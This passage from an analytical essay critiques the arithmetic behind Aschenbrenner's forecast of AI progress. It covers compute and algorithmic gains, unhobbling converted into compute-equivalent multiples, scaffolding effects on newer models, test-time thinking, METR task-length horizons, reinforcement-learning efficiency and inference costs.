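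Slower compute growth might take time to slow AI progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expects compute growth to slow by around 2029 and guesses that AI progress would slow two or three years later. A forecaster who applies the elasticity immediately would then be too pessimistic about the early years, but the delay would not change the eventual rate of progress.

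### Adding the low ends and the high ends

Adding the ends of Aschenbrenner's two ranges, 2–3 OOMs for compute and 1–3 for algorithms, gives the right range for the total only if the two are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, the range is narrower.

The usual formula for combining uncertainties shows by how much. Suppose both ranges are symmetrical and cover the same share of outcomes, which Aschenbrenner does not specify. Compute is then 2.5 ± 0.5 and algorithms are 2 ± 1. The total is 4.5, plus or minus

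√(0.5² + 1² + 2r × 0.5 × 1)

where r is the correlation between the two inputs, from −1 to 1.

| Correlation | Range of the total, in OOMs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0–6.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2–5.8 |
| 0 | 3.4–5.6 |
| −0.5 | 3.6–5.4 |

If algorithmic progress depends on compute, the two gains are positively correlated, and Aschenbrenner's wide range is more reasonable than it would be if they were independent. Investment also moves both in the same direction, because a fall in funding would reduce both the size of the largest training runs and the research that improves algorithms.

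On the other hand, a developer short of chips has more reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek, under American export controls, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. But one developer's response is weak evidence about the whole field, and Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods were compute-dependent.

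Correlation affects the chance of landing near the ends of the range, but the ends could also be wrong. Both of Aschenbrenner's low ends assume that investment continues. If compute growth halved and algorithmic progress slowed in response with an elasticity of 0.5, the two would add 2.5 OOMs over four years, below his minimum of 3.

### Why adding works as a rough rule

The case for adding is strongest for short forecasts in which compute keeps growing at its usual pace. Researchers measured past algorithmic progress while compute was growing quickly, so the measured rate already includes any algorithmic gains that came from larger runs and experiments. If both trends continue, the forecaster can add them without knowing how much one depends on the other. Compute roughly followed its trend through mid-2025, and Aschenbrenner's forecast ends in 2027, before the slowdown he expects.

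The scale effect also seems to be small among transformers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares a modern transformer with one that lacks four later improvements and finds exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. This makes s about 0.04, which adds less than 0.1 OOMs over a hundredfold increase in compute. Dwarkesh also offers some support, since a model that adds one effect for the design and one for the training text explains 88% of the variation in test scores. That result is for scores, though, and a small shortfall in score can represent a large multiple of compute, which may be why the combined gain still fell well below the product.

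Most of these errors are also smaller than the uncertainty in the rates. Estimates of 3x and 6x a year for algorithmic efficiency differ by 1.2 OOMs over four years. The overlap between data and model improvements reduced the combined gain by about 0.5 OOMs over six years. The exception is the possible 0.85 OOMs from the switch to transformers, which would remove a large part of the algorithmic gain unless new methods of similar value replaced it.

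A new architecture could instead make the simple sum too low. If its scaling curve were steeper than the transformer's by the same ratio as the transformer's is to the LSTM's, its initial advantage would grow by about 0.8 OOMs with a hundredfold increase in compute. Aschenbrenner counts such a breakthrough as a fixed multiplier of about 10x.

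## What unhobbling covers and how it is converted into compute

The 2024 essay's total leaves out unhobbling, so a forecaster who wants to add it must first express it as a multiple of training compute. Aschenbrenner thinks unhobbling releases abilities that a base model already has, often for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. He compares an unaided model to a person who must answer a hard math problem with the first thing that comes to mind. With a scratchpad, that person could solve much harder problems.

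### The list and its figures

His list has six kinds of change:

| Change | What developers alter | Figure in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning on human ratings | The model's parameters | Equal to a model over 100x larger, judged by raters' preference |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | Over 10x effective compute on math and reasoning |
| Scaffolding | The software around the model | GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on HumanEval; GPT-4 goes from about 2% to 14–23% on SWE-bench |
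| Tools | The programs a model can call, such as a web browser | None |
| Longer context | How much text the model can take in at once | From 2,000 tokens to over 1 million |
| Other post-training | The model's parameters, by further tuning of the same base model | About 50% to 72% on MATH, about 40% to 50% on GPQA |

HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, SWE-bench consists of real software engineering tasks, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

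Only the first two rows give even a rough multiple of compute. For longer context, Aschenbrenner argues that a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant material can outperform a much larger one with only 4,000, but he doesn't estimate by how much. He gives the example of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and a grammar in its prompt. For post-training, he adds that GPT-4 gained nearly 100 points on a chatbot leaderboard after its release. That is about the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, which differ about 50-fold in price. Like other price ratios, this one can't be used as a multiple of training compute.

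### Where the numbers come from

The 100x figure goes back to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 in three steps. They trained it on answers that people had written, trained a second model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce answers that the second model scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so the original training of the larger model took 135 times as much compute, a difference of 2.1 OOMs.

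Raters compared the models' answers to prompts from OpenAI's own customers. The reinforcement learning also optimized for raters' preference, so this measure shows the method at its best. On several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, early versions of the tuned models did worse than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. Adding a few examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt gave part of the advantage without any tuning. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with these examples only 71% of the time.

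The figure for chain-of-thought prompting is close to an estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which used published results for PaLM, a family of Google models. On two sets of math word problems, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did, which makes the prompt worth about 9x in compute. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made scaling look less effective than it should have and so inflated the estimate for prompting.

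Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models that probably didn't have this fault. On seven of eight tests the gain was 1.2x to 2x, or 0.1 to 0.3 OOMs. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model scored below the smaller one and the calculation gave a meaningless result. The results don't refute a 10x gain on math, because most of the tests involve little of it, but they show that 10x is a poor guide to what the technique adds elsewhere.

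The HumanEval result in the scaffolding row comes from the program Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which has the model propose several solutions, test them, reflect on what failed and continue from the most promising attempt. Aschenbrenner calls this simple scaffolding, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it multiplies the compute spent on each problem by 80. The SWE-bench result comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know how well Devin works in practice.

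The essay's broadest evidence is a series of success rates on agent tasks: 5% for the GPT-4 base model, 20% for GPT-4 as released, and nearly 40% a year later. It comes from METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models. METR tested agents on 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server, fixing a broken machine and answering questions that require browsing. Its results separate two causes that the essay's last step combines:

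| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training to June 2023, simple scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| Same model with METR's best tools and scaffold | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's post-training accounts for about three quarters of the rise. METR's own additions raised the rate by 8 points, which was not statistically significant. These additions included extra tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

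METR compares the effect of post-training to that of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. If GPT-4 used about 10 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, post-training was worth roughly 1 OOM on these tasks. This estimate could be too high, because METR spent only a day or two improving the prompts for the base model and kept some groups of tasks only after seeing that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve a few. It could be too low, because METR lacked full access to the model and left many obvious techniques untried.

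### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues designed a common unit for such results. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the enhancement does:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would perform as well.
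4. Divide C′ by C.

The team ran no experiments and relied on results in other papers, which seldom allow the third step to be done exactly. It usually looked for a small enhanced model that outperformed a larger plain one, and took the ratio of their training compute as a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for instance, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is at least 20x.

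The paper sorts enhancements into five types. One example of each:

| Type | Example | Gain | Gain in OOMs | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, on facts, arithmetic and dates | over 20x | over 1.3 | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, on several tests | about 9x | about 1 | 10x |
| Scaffolding | LATS, on HumanEval | over 10x | over 1 | about 80x |
| Solution choice | A second model picks the best of 100 answers, on math | over 26x | over 1.4 | 200x |
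| Data | Tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10x | about 1 | unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5x and some were above 20x. Tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, gives a typical gain of 5x to 30x, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs, the range Aschenbrenner quotes.

He applies it to "scaffolding, tool use, and so on", but the support for scaffolding is thin. The paper calculates a gain for only one scaffold, LATS. Its other estimate for LATS, about 400x on a question-answering test, relies on two data points. For most agents Davidson and colleagues gave no figure, because a bare language model can't browse the web or run an experiment. No amount of extra training compute would let it match the agent, so C′ doesn't exist.

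The data example is a form of distillation, so its 10x says nothing about progress at the frontier.

### From a test score to OOMs

The paper's estimate for verifiers shows the full conversion. A verifier is a model that scores proposed solutions to a math problem so that the system can submit the best one. OpenAI researchers trained some verifiers only on whether the final answer was right, and others on human checks of every reasoning step. Training on checks of every step raised the system's score by about 8 percentage points.

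To convert the 8 points, the team needed to know how much extra compute raises the same score. A model pretrained with about 200 times as much compute scored 72% instead of 52% with the ordinary verifier. That is 20 points for log10(200) = 2.3 OOMs, or 8.7 points per OOM. The gain from checking every step is therefore

8 / 8.7 = 0.92 OOMs, or 10^0.92 ≈ 8x

The tuning itself took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, though people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps.

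This calculation assumes that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the slope estimated from two models. An error in the slope has a large effect because the slope is in the exponent. If extra compute added half as many points per OOM, the same 8 points would be worth 1.8 OOMs, or about 70x.

### One enhancement, many values

An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain varies by task because it depends on both how much the enhancement improves performance and how much extra training compute would have improved performance on the same task. When extra compute barely raises scores on a test, even a small improvement from an enhancement converts to a very large compute multiplier.

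| Enhancement | Among the largest gains | Among the smallest gains |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's tuning | over 3,900x, following instructions | none, many standard language tests |
| Toolformer | over 20x, facts, arithmetic and dates | none, translation |
| Chain of thought | over 67x, a letter-joining puzzle | 1.2x, a broad knowledge test |
| Tuning PaLM on cleaned scientific text | 1,700x, competition math | 5x, grade-school math |

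Toolformer gained nothing in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The 1,700x for competition math comes from a straight-line fit to the MATH benchmark. When the tuned model, Google's Minerva, also took a majority vote among its answers, the fit gave 1.2 million x, or 6.1 OOMs. That would be more than Aschenbrenner's highest estimate for all the growth in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these values implausibly high and attribute them to the fit.

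The reported gains are probably also too high because researchers who introduce a technique tend to test it where it does well, and they have more reason to compare it with a larger model when the comparison favors the technique.

The most important limitation for a forecast is that enhancements improve fewer abilities than compute does. More pretraining improves a model on almost everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. If a technique improves math performance as much as 10x more training compute would, it still doesn't improve the model as much overall, so adding 1 OOM to the total for it overstates progress. The most general techniques, such as chat tuning and agent scaffolds, come closer to justifying the addition.

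### Why 10x and 5x need not make 50x

Two enhancements worth 10x and 5x in training compute are worth 50x together only if they correct different mistakes. Suppose each 10x increase in training compute adds 10 points on a 100-problem test, and one enhancement alone adds 10 points (10x) while another adds 7 (5x). Together they add 17 points (50x) if they fix different problems, but only 10 points (10x) if the first already fixes every problem the second does.

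| Overlap between the problems they fix | Points gained together | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 50x |
| 5 problems | 12 | 16x |
| All 7 problems | 10 | 10x |

Two enhancements can also produce a larger gain together than the product of their separate gains. For example, a program that plans web research is useless to a model without a browser, and a browser is less useful without a plan.

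Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains from different techniques usually overlap, but they found too few studies that report gains both separately and together. The results for PaLM varied widely by test. After the model was tuned on scientific text, majority voting multiplied the gain by 1.2 on grade-school math, 2.4 on a broader science test and about 36 on university-level problems. The results for the coding system AlphaCode are more discouraging. Its developers added six techniques, one after another, to a model with 1 billion parameters, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six lowered the score slightly. Together, the six were equivalent to about 6x the compute, or 0.8 OOMs.

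Multiplying the typical values for several techniques would soon give absurdly large results. Five techniques at 10x each would come to 5 OOMs, as much as Aschenbrenner's best guess for all growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency after GPT-4. The 3,900x for InstructGPT is itself the product of 30x for training on written answers and 130x for the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Forecasting future gains

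Counting OOMs requires a yearly rate, but the compute-equivalent gain of a technique is a one-time amount. Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking how the gain from the best available enhancements grows over time. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI's risk-assessment work, attempts this. SaferAI is interested in models whose parameters are public or stolen. Outsiders can keep adding enhancements to such a model, so a risk assessment made on the day of release will understate what it can eventually do.

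The forecast extends the 2023 survey and keeps its unit, the compute-equivalent gain for an average task. This unit has the problems described above, since an average hides the difference between a 1,700x gain and a 5x gain from the same technique. The two forecasters call their estimates of the rate of improvement very rough. They describe the work as context for planned experiments, with a lot of guesswork that they don't always justify well. They mainly conclude that the existing data are insufficient. They want experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous abilities, which would avoid the conversion into compute.

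The same caution applies to the rate of 0.5 OOMs a year that some readers of the 2024 essay assign to unhobbling. To sustain that rate, developers would need a new enhancement worth 10x every two years, and each one would have to help with most tasks and stack fully with everything already in use. If overlap halved each enhancement's value in OOMs, they would need one every year.

One reason to expect further gains is that researchers have often improved on earlier enhancements, as they did with verifiers. Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often benefited more, since small models struggled to learn to use tools, and they expected new enhancements to become available as models grew. But they thought some techniques, such as majority voting, might give only one-time gains, and Aschenbrenner thinks unhobbling is probably finite.

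### What scaffolding adds to stronger models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that scaffolding, which researchers now often call a harness, has added less on coding tasks as models have improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%.

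The gap narrowed more than it inevitably would near the top of a scale. The best scaffold multiplied the odds of success by 2.3 for the older model and by 1.3 for the newer ones. Even the 1.3 overstates the benefit of scaffolding, because the lowest score came from Opus 4 and at least one of the higher ones came from its successor, Opus 4.5.

In the survey, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 with the same scaffold added 24 points. By comparison, the choice of scaffold made a difference of 20 points for the older model and 4.4 points for the newer ones. A high score doesn't require an elaborate scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent, which its developers deliberately kept minimal, scores about 74% or more on the same benchmark, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026).

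Weak models still gain a great deal from scaffolding. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds to help a weaker one solve problems about what other people believe. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's score from 0.49 to 0.91, and the model beat an unaided Gemini 3.5 Flash on several tasks. Stronger target models made fewer mistakes for a scaffold to correct, and the scaffold was more likely to interfere with answers that were already right.

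Adding features to a harness can also make a strong model perform worse. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) compares harnesses on scientific research tasks. With Claude Opus 4.7, a minimal harness outscored two feature-rich ones, Hermes Agent (64.6%) and Claude Code (62.2%). The choice of harness mattered less for the weaker MiniMax-M2.7, which scored between 56% and 58% with every harness.

The main evidence against a steady decline is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled test on general-assistant tasks such as browsing and reading files. It compared five models on three scaffolds: a single loop of reasoning and acting; a team of planner, actor and rater; and a planner followed by an executor. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 points,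 the largest gap in the study. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only 6 points, so the effect seems to depend more on model family than on strength.

The 28-point gap needs some discounting. It excludes runs that failed because of a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The single-loop scaffold also used a different web browsing tool from the other two, which could explain part of its disadvantage. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to limit costs, and a model that plans at length by itself may have less use for a separate planner. His result is still a good reason not to assume that scaffolding gains disappear as models improve.

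A scaffold that is hard to beat on average can also fail on problems that the same model solves under other scaffolds. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 184 software issues in total under several human-designed scaffolds, but only 147 under the best single scaffold. The difference of 37 overstates how many more issues a better scaffold could solve, since repeated runs of the same scaffold would probably also solve somewhat different issues.

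The parts of a scaffold that still help seem to be the ones that give a model something it lacks. *Harness Engineering* describes a system that starts with only a command line and revises its own harness automatically. Long-term memory raised the system's score by 5.6 points, new tools by 3.3 and other control software by 2.2, while rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions) lowered it by 2.3. A lack of long-term memory came first on Aschenbrenner's list of what still hobbled models in 2024. Benchmarks of separate, fairly short tasks probably understate the value of memory for the weeks-long projects he had in mind.

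## Longer thinking at run time

Aschenbrenner expected that letting models think longer before they answer would be an especially important unhobbling. In early 2024, models could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens before they tended to go off track or get stuck. Longer context windows had mostly helped them read more rather than write more. He called the unused potential of longer thinking a "test-time compute overhang".

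To show the scale of longer thinking, Situational Awareness converts tokens into human working time. It treats each token as a word of inner monologue and assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The first three columns of the table come from Situational Awareness. The last column uses a typical number of tokens for each row to check the equivalents in human working time.

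| Tokens of reasoning | Extra test-time compute | Aschenbrenner's equivalent | Time at 100 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds (ChatGPT in 2024) | – | A few minutes | 300 tokens: 3 minutes |
| Thousands | 1 OOM | Half an hour | 3,000 tokens: 30 minutes |
| Tens of thousands | 2 OOMs | Half a workday | 30,000 tokens: 5 hours |
| Hundreds of thousands | 3 OOMs | A workweek | 300,000 tokens: 50 hours |
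| Millions | 4 OOMs | Multiple months | 3 million tokens: 500 hours, or about 3 months |

The equivalents are consistent with the assumed speed. The less secure assumption is that a model gains as much from each extra token as a person gains from each extra moment of thought, even after millions of tokens. If so, Aschenbrenner argues, models could improve enormously without becoming smarter per token, just as a person can do far more in a few months than in a few minutes.

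### The exchange rate from Hex

Aschenbrenner relies on a study of Hex to convert thinking time into training compute. Hex is a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. The networks ranged from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved copies at many stages of training, which gave him 2,800 players trained with very different amounts of compute.

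Before each move, an AlphaZero player explores possible continuations, and its network judges the positions they lead to. A larger search takes more compute per move. Jones used a search of 64 positions during training, then varied it from 1 to 512 when testing players on the 9×9 board. For every 10x increase in training compute, a player could search about 1/15 as many positions and still play equally well. Since log10(15) is about 1.2, 1 OOM of training compute was worth about 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute.

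Aschenbrenner applies this rate to the 4 OOMs in his table:

4 / 1.2 = 3.3 OOMs

He rounds this down to 3 OOMs of pretraining compute and compares it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The arithmetic is sound and the rounding is cautious. The comparison works only if the jump includes better algorithms, because he estimates that compute grew by 1.5 to 2 OOMs between those two models.

The rate is much less certain to apply to language models. Jones varied the search over 2.7 OOMs, so even in Hex a gain of 4 OOMs would be an extrapolation. He also found that each player's strength follows an S-curve as its search grows. In Hex the curve levels off at perfect play, but a language model might level off well before it solves the problem. A Hex program also has the exact rules, so it can play out a line of moves and determine who wins. A model thinking about a business plan has no such check, and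 an early mistake can spoil the reasoning that follows.

Jones's explanation for the trade-off does not depend on the game, though. At test time a program only has to find a good answer to one problem, while training has to improve its answers to every problem it might face. This explanation should apply to language too, but it gives no reason to expect a rate of 1.2.

### How models learned to reason at length

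Aschenbrenner thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to think for longer. He noted that the internet contains very little text in which someone writes down every thought over a month of work, so models could not have learned this skill from pretraining.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its parameters and training method. Other leading developers soon had reasoning models too, and these became the norm among frontier models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2024 described reinforcement learning on chains of thought as "a new focus of scaling".

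The training works roughly as follows:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known results or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The program gives each attempt a score, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
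4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Attempts in which the model checks a step, notices a mistake or tries another approach succeed more often, so these habits become more common. The attempts also get longer, because long attempts are more often right. DeepSeek saw both changes in R1-Zero, a version of R1 that it trained without any examples of worked reasoning.

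Models learn slowly from reinforcement learning, given the compute it uses. An attempt of 10,000 tokens may be marked only right or wrong, with no indication of which tokens helped, whereas in pretraining every token provides feedback. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning therefore gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) summarizes this and his other work on scaling.

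### Task length as a test

If models can think productively for longer, they should be able to complete longer tasks. METR gives AI agents tasks that people have also done, mostly in software, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent may finish much faster.

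| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). METR corrected its statistical method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

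GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon matches the first row of Aschenbrenner's table. By March 2026 the horizon had grown at least 270-fold, or 2.4 of the 4 OOMs he thought longer thinking could unlock. Reaching 500 hours would take another 31-fold increase, or about five doublings. At the recent pace of about one doubling every four months, that would happen in late 2027, almost exactly on his schedule. But this is not a clean test of his exchange rate, because better base models and scaffolding also lengthened the horizon.

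In May METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had, and it described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

That update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect this pattern if models were trained on checkable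 problems.

Equal proportional increases in METR's time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the gain between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in the easier range, so it probably overstates progress. Later gains do not have this problem.

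A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work a task contains. With a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

P = 0.5^(t / h)

For P to be 99%, t has to be about 1.5% of h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. A later analysis by Gus Hamilton, also covered in Tremlett and Ord's thread, found that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If so, more failures come early, and the 99% horizon is even shorter for the same 50% horizon. Hamilton's estimates of the 99% horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so the real figure is poorly known.

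Data from actual use support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of research task an AI can handle inside a company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Benchmark tasks have to be easy to grade automatically, so they leave out much of the mess of ordinary work, which Aschenbrenner's agent would have to handle for weeks at a time.

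### How much of the gain comes from longer chains

A reasoning model can score higher because reinforcement learning improved its answers at a given length, or because it learned to use longer answers. Ord separated the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far the older model fell below that line at its own number of tokens. He credited that gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

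| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition math) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the older model's. An earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed only about half of the gain to longer chains. Their baseline was the reasoning model with its thinking switched off, which still wrote about twice as much as the older model, so they counted some of the benefit of length in the other half.

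Ord's split describes where the extra points came from, not what would have happened without reinforcement learning. The older model could not have made good use of chains 30 times as long, so the gain from longer chains also depended on the training. The split still helps forecasters because it shows that most of the gain appears only when someone pays to run the model for longer. The data cover one pair of models from one company, and Ord calls for the same analysis across successive generations of reasoning models.

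Ord also asked how much further reinforcement learning can go. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, one plotted against reinforcement learning compute and the other against test-time compute. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes his reading, 100x more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100x more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so Ord concluded that it takes 10,000x more reinforcement learning compute to match 100x more test-time compute.

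The extra thinking multiplied the odds of success by 16, and the extra training multiplied them by about 4. Since 16 is 4 squared, the extra thinking again had twice the effect in OOMs, so the ratio does not come from the way percentages bunch up near 0 and 100.

Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often more efficient than reinforcement learning for improving a model on tasks it can solve by thinking longer. But it considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord had only a few points to estimate each slope from. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method called Scaled RL gained more than twice as much per OOM as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If frontier developers have made a similar improvement since o1, the gap that Ord measured has largely closed.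 Epoch also points out that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks that it could not do before with any amount of thinking, including many of METR's.

### What long tasks cost

The time horizon does not account for cost, because METR lets its agents run until their performance stops improving. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR graph to estimate what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. A software engineer cost at least $120 an hour. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour on the tasks where it was cheapest and $13 at the point where its performance leveled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, half of which it failed.

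These curves also show that the Hex rate holds at most over a limited range for any one model. A person's output rises steadily with the hours they work, but every model on METR's graph reached a point where more tokens brought almost no improvement. Developers have to train a better model to extend the range. Ord calls his evidence moderate, and he suspects that the costs for OpenAI's models are several times too high because METR estimated them from o1's prices.

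Some rise in cost is expected as tasks get longer, because an agent needs more tokens to do eight hours of work than to do one. Cost becomes a problem for a forecast only if it grows faster than the value of the work. Epoch AI repeats Ryan Greenblatt's point that the important comparison is with human cost. In Ord's data, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, but the correlation was weak. Ben West, a participant in the thread with Tremlett and Ord, doubted that a task twice as long is worth only twice as much.

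Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of any given ability soon falls, by its estimate very roughly 5x to 10x a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the same range for benchmark prices. One cause is that models learn to reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about 3x in eight months, or 5x a year. Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in practice, which would make the drop look larger than it is.

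### What a recurring cost does to the count

A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer thinking with every answer. Suppose a developer wants an improvement equal to 1 OOM of training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run 10 times as large produces a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each answer costs about 3.2 times as much. At Jones's rate, the developer could instead have the existing model think 15 times as long.

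| Option | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Train with 10x the compute | 10T + 3.2nc |
| Think 15x longer | T + 15nc |

Longer thinking is cheaper than a larger training run until nc, the bill for answers at their original length, reaches about three quarters of T. According to Ord, the major companies were already starting to spend more compute on serving models than on training them, so a larger run would be cheaper if they lengthened every answer. In practice only some questions need long chains, and a developer can offer longer thinking immediately, while a tenfold larger run takes about two years at a growth rate of 0.5 OOMs a year.

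This means the forecast can no longer use a single value for a model's effective compute. Even if Jones's rate applied, the 3 extra OOMs would count only on problems where someone paid for 10,000 times as much thinking. A forecast that includes thinking time in its total therefore needs to give the cost per task.

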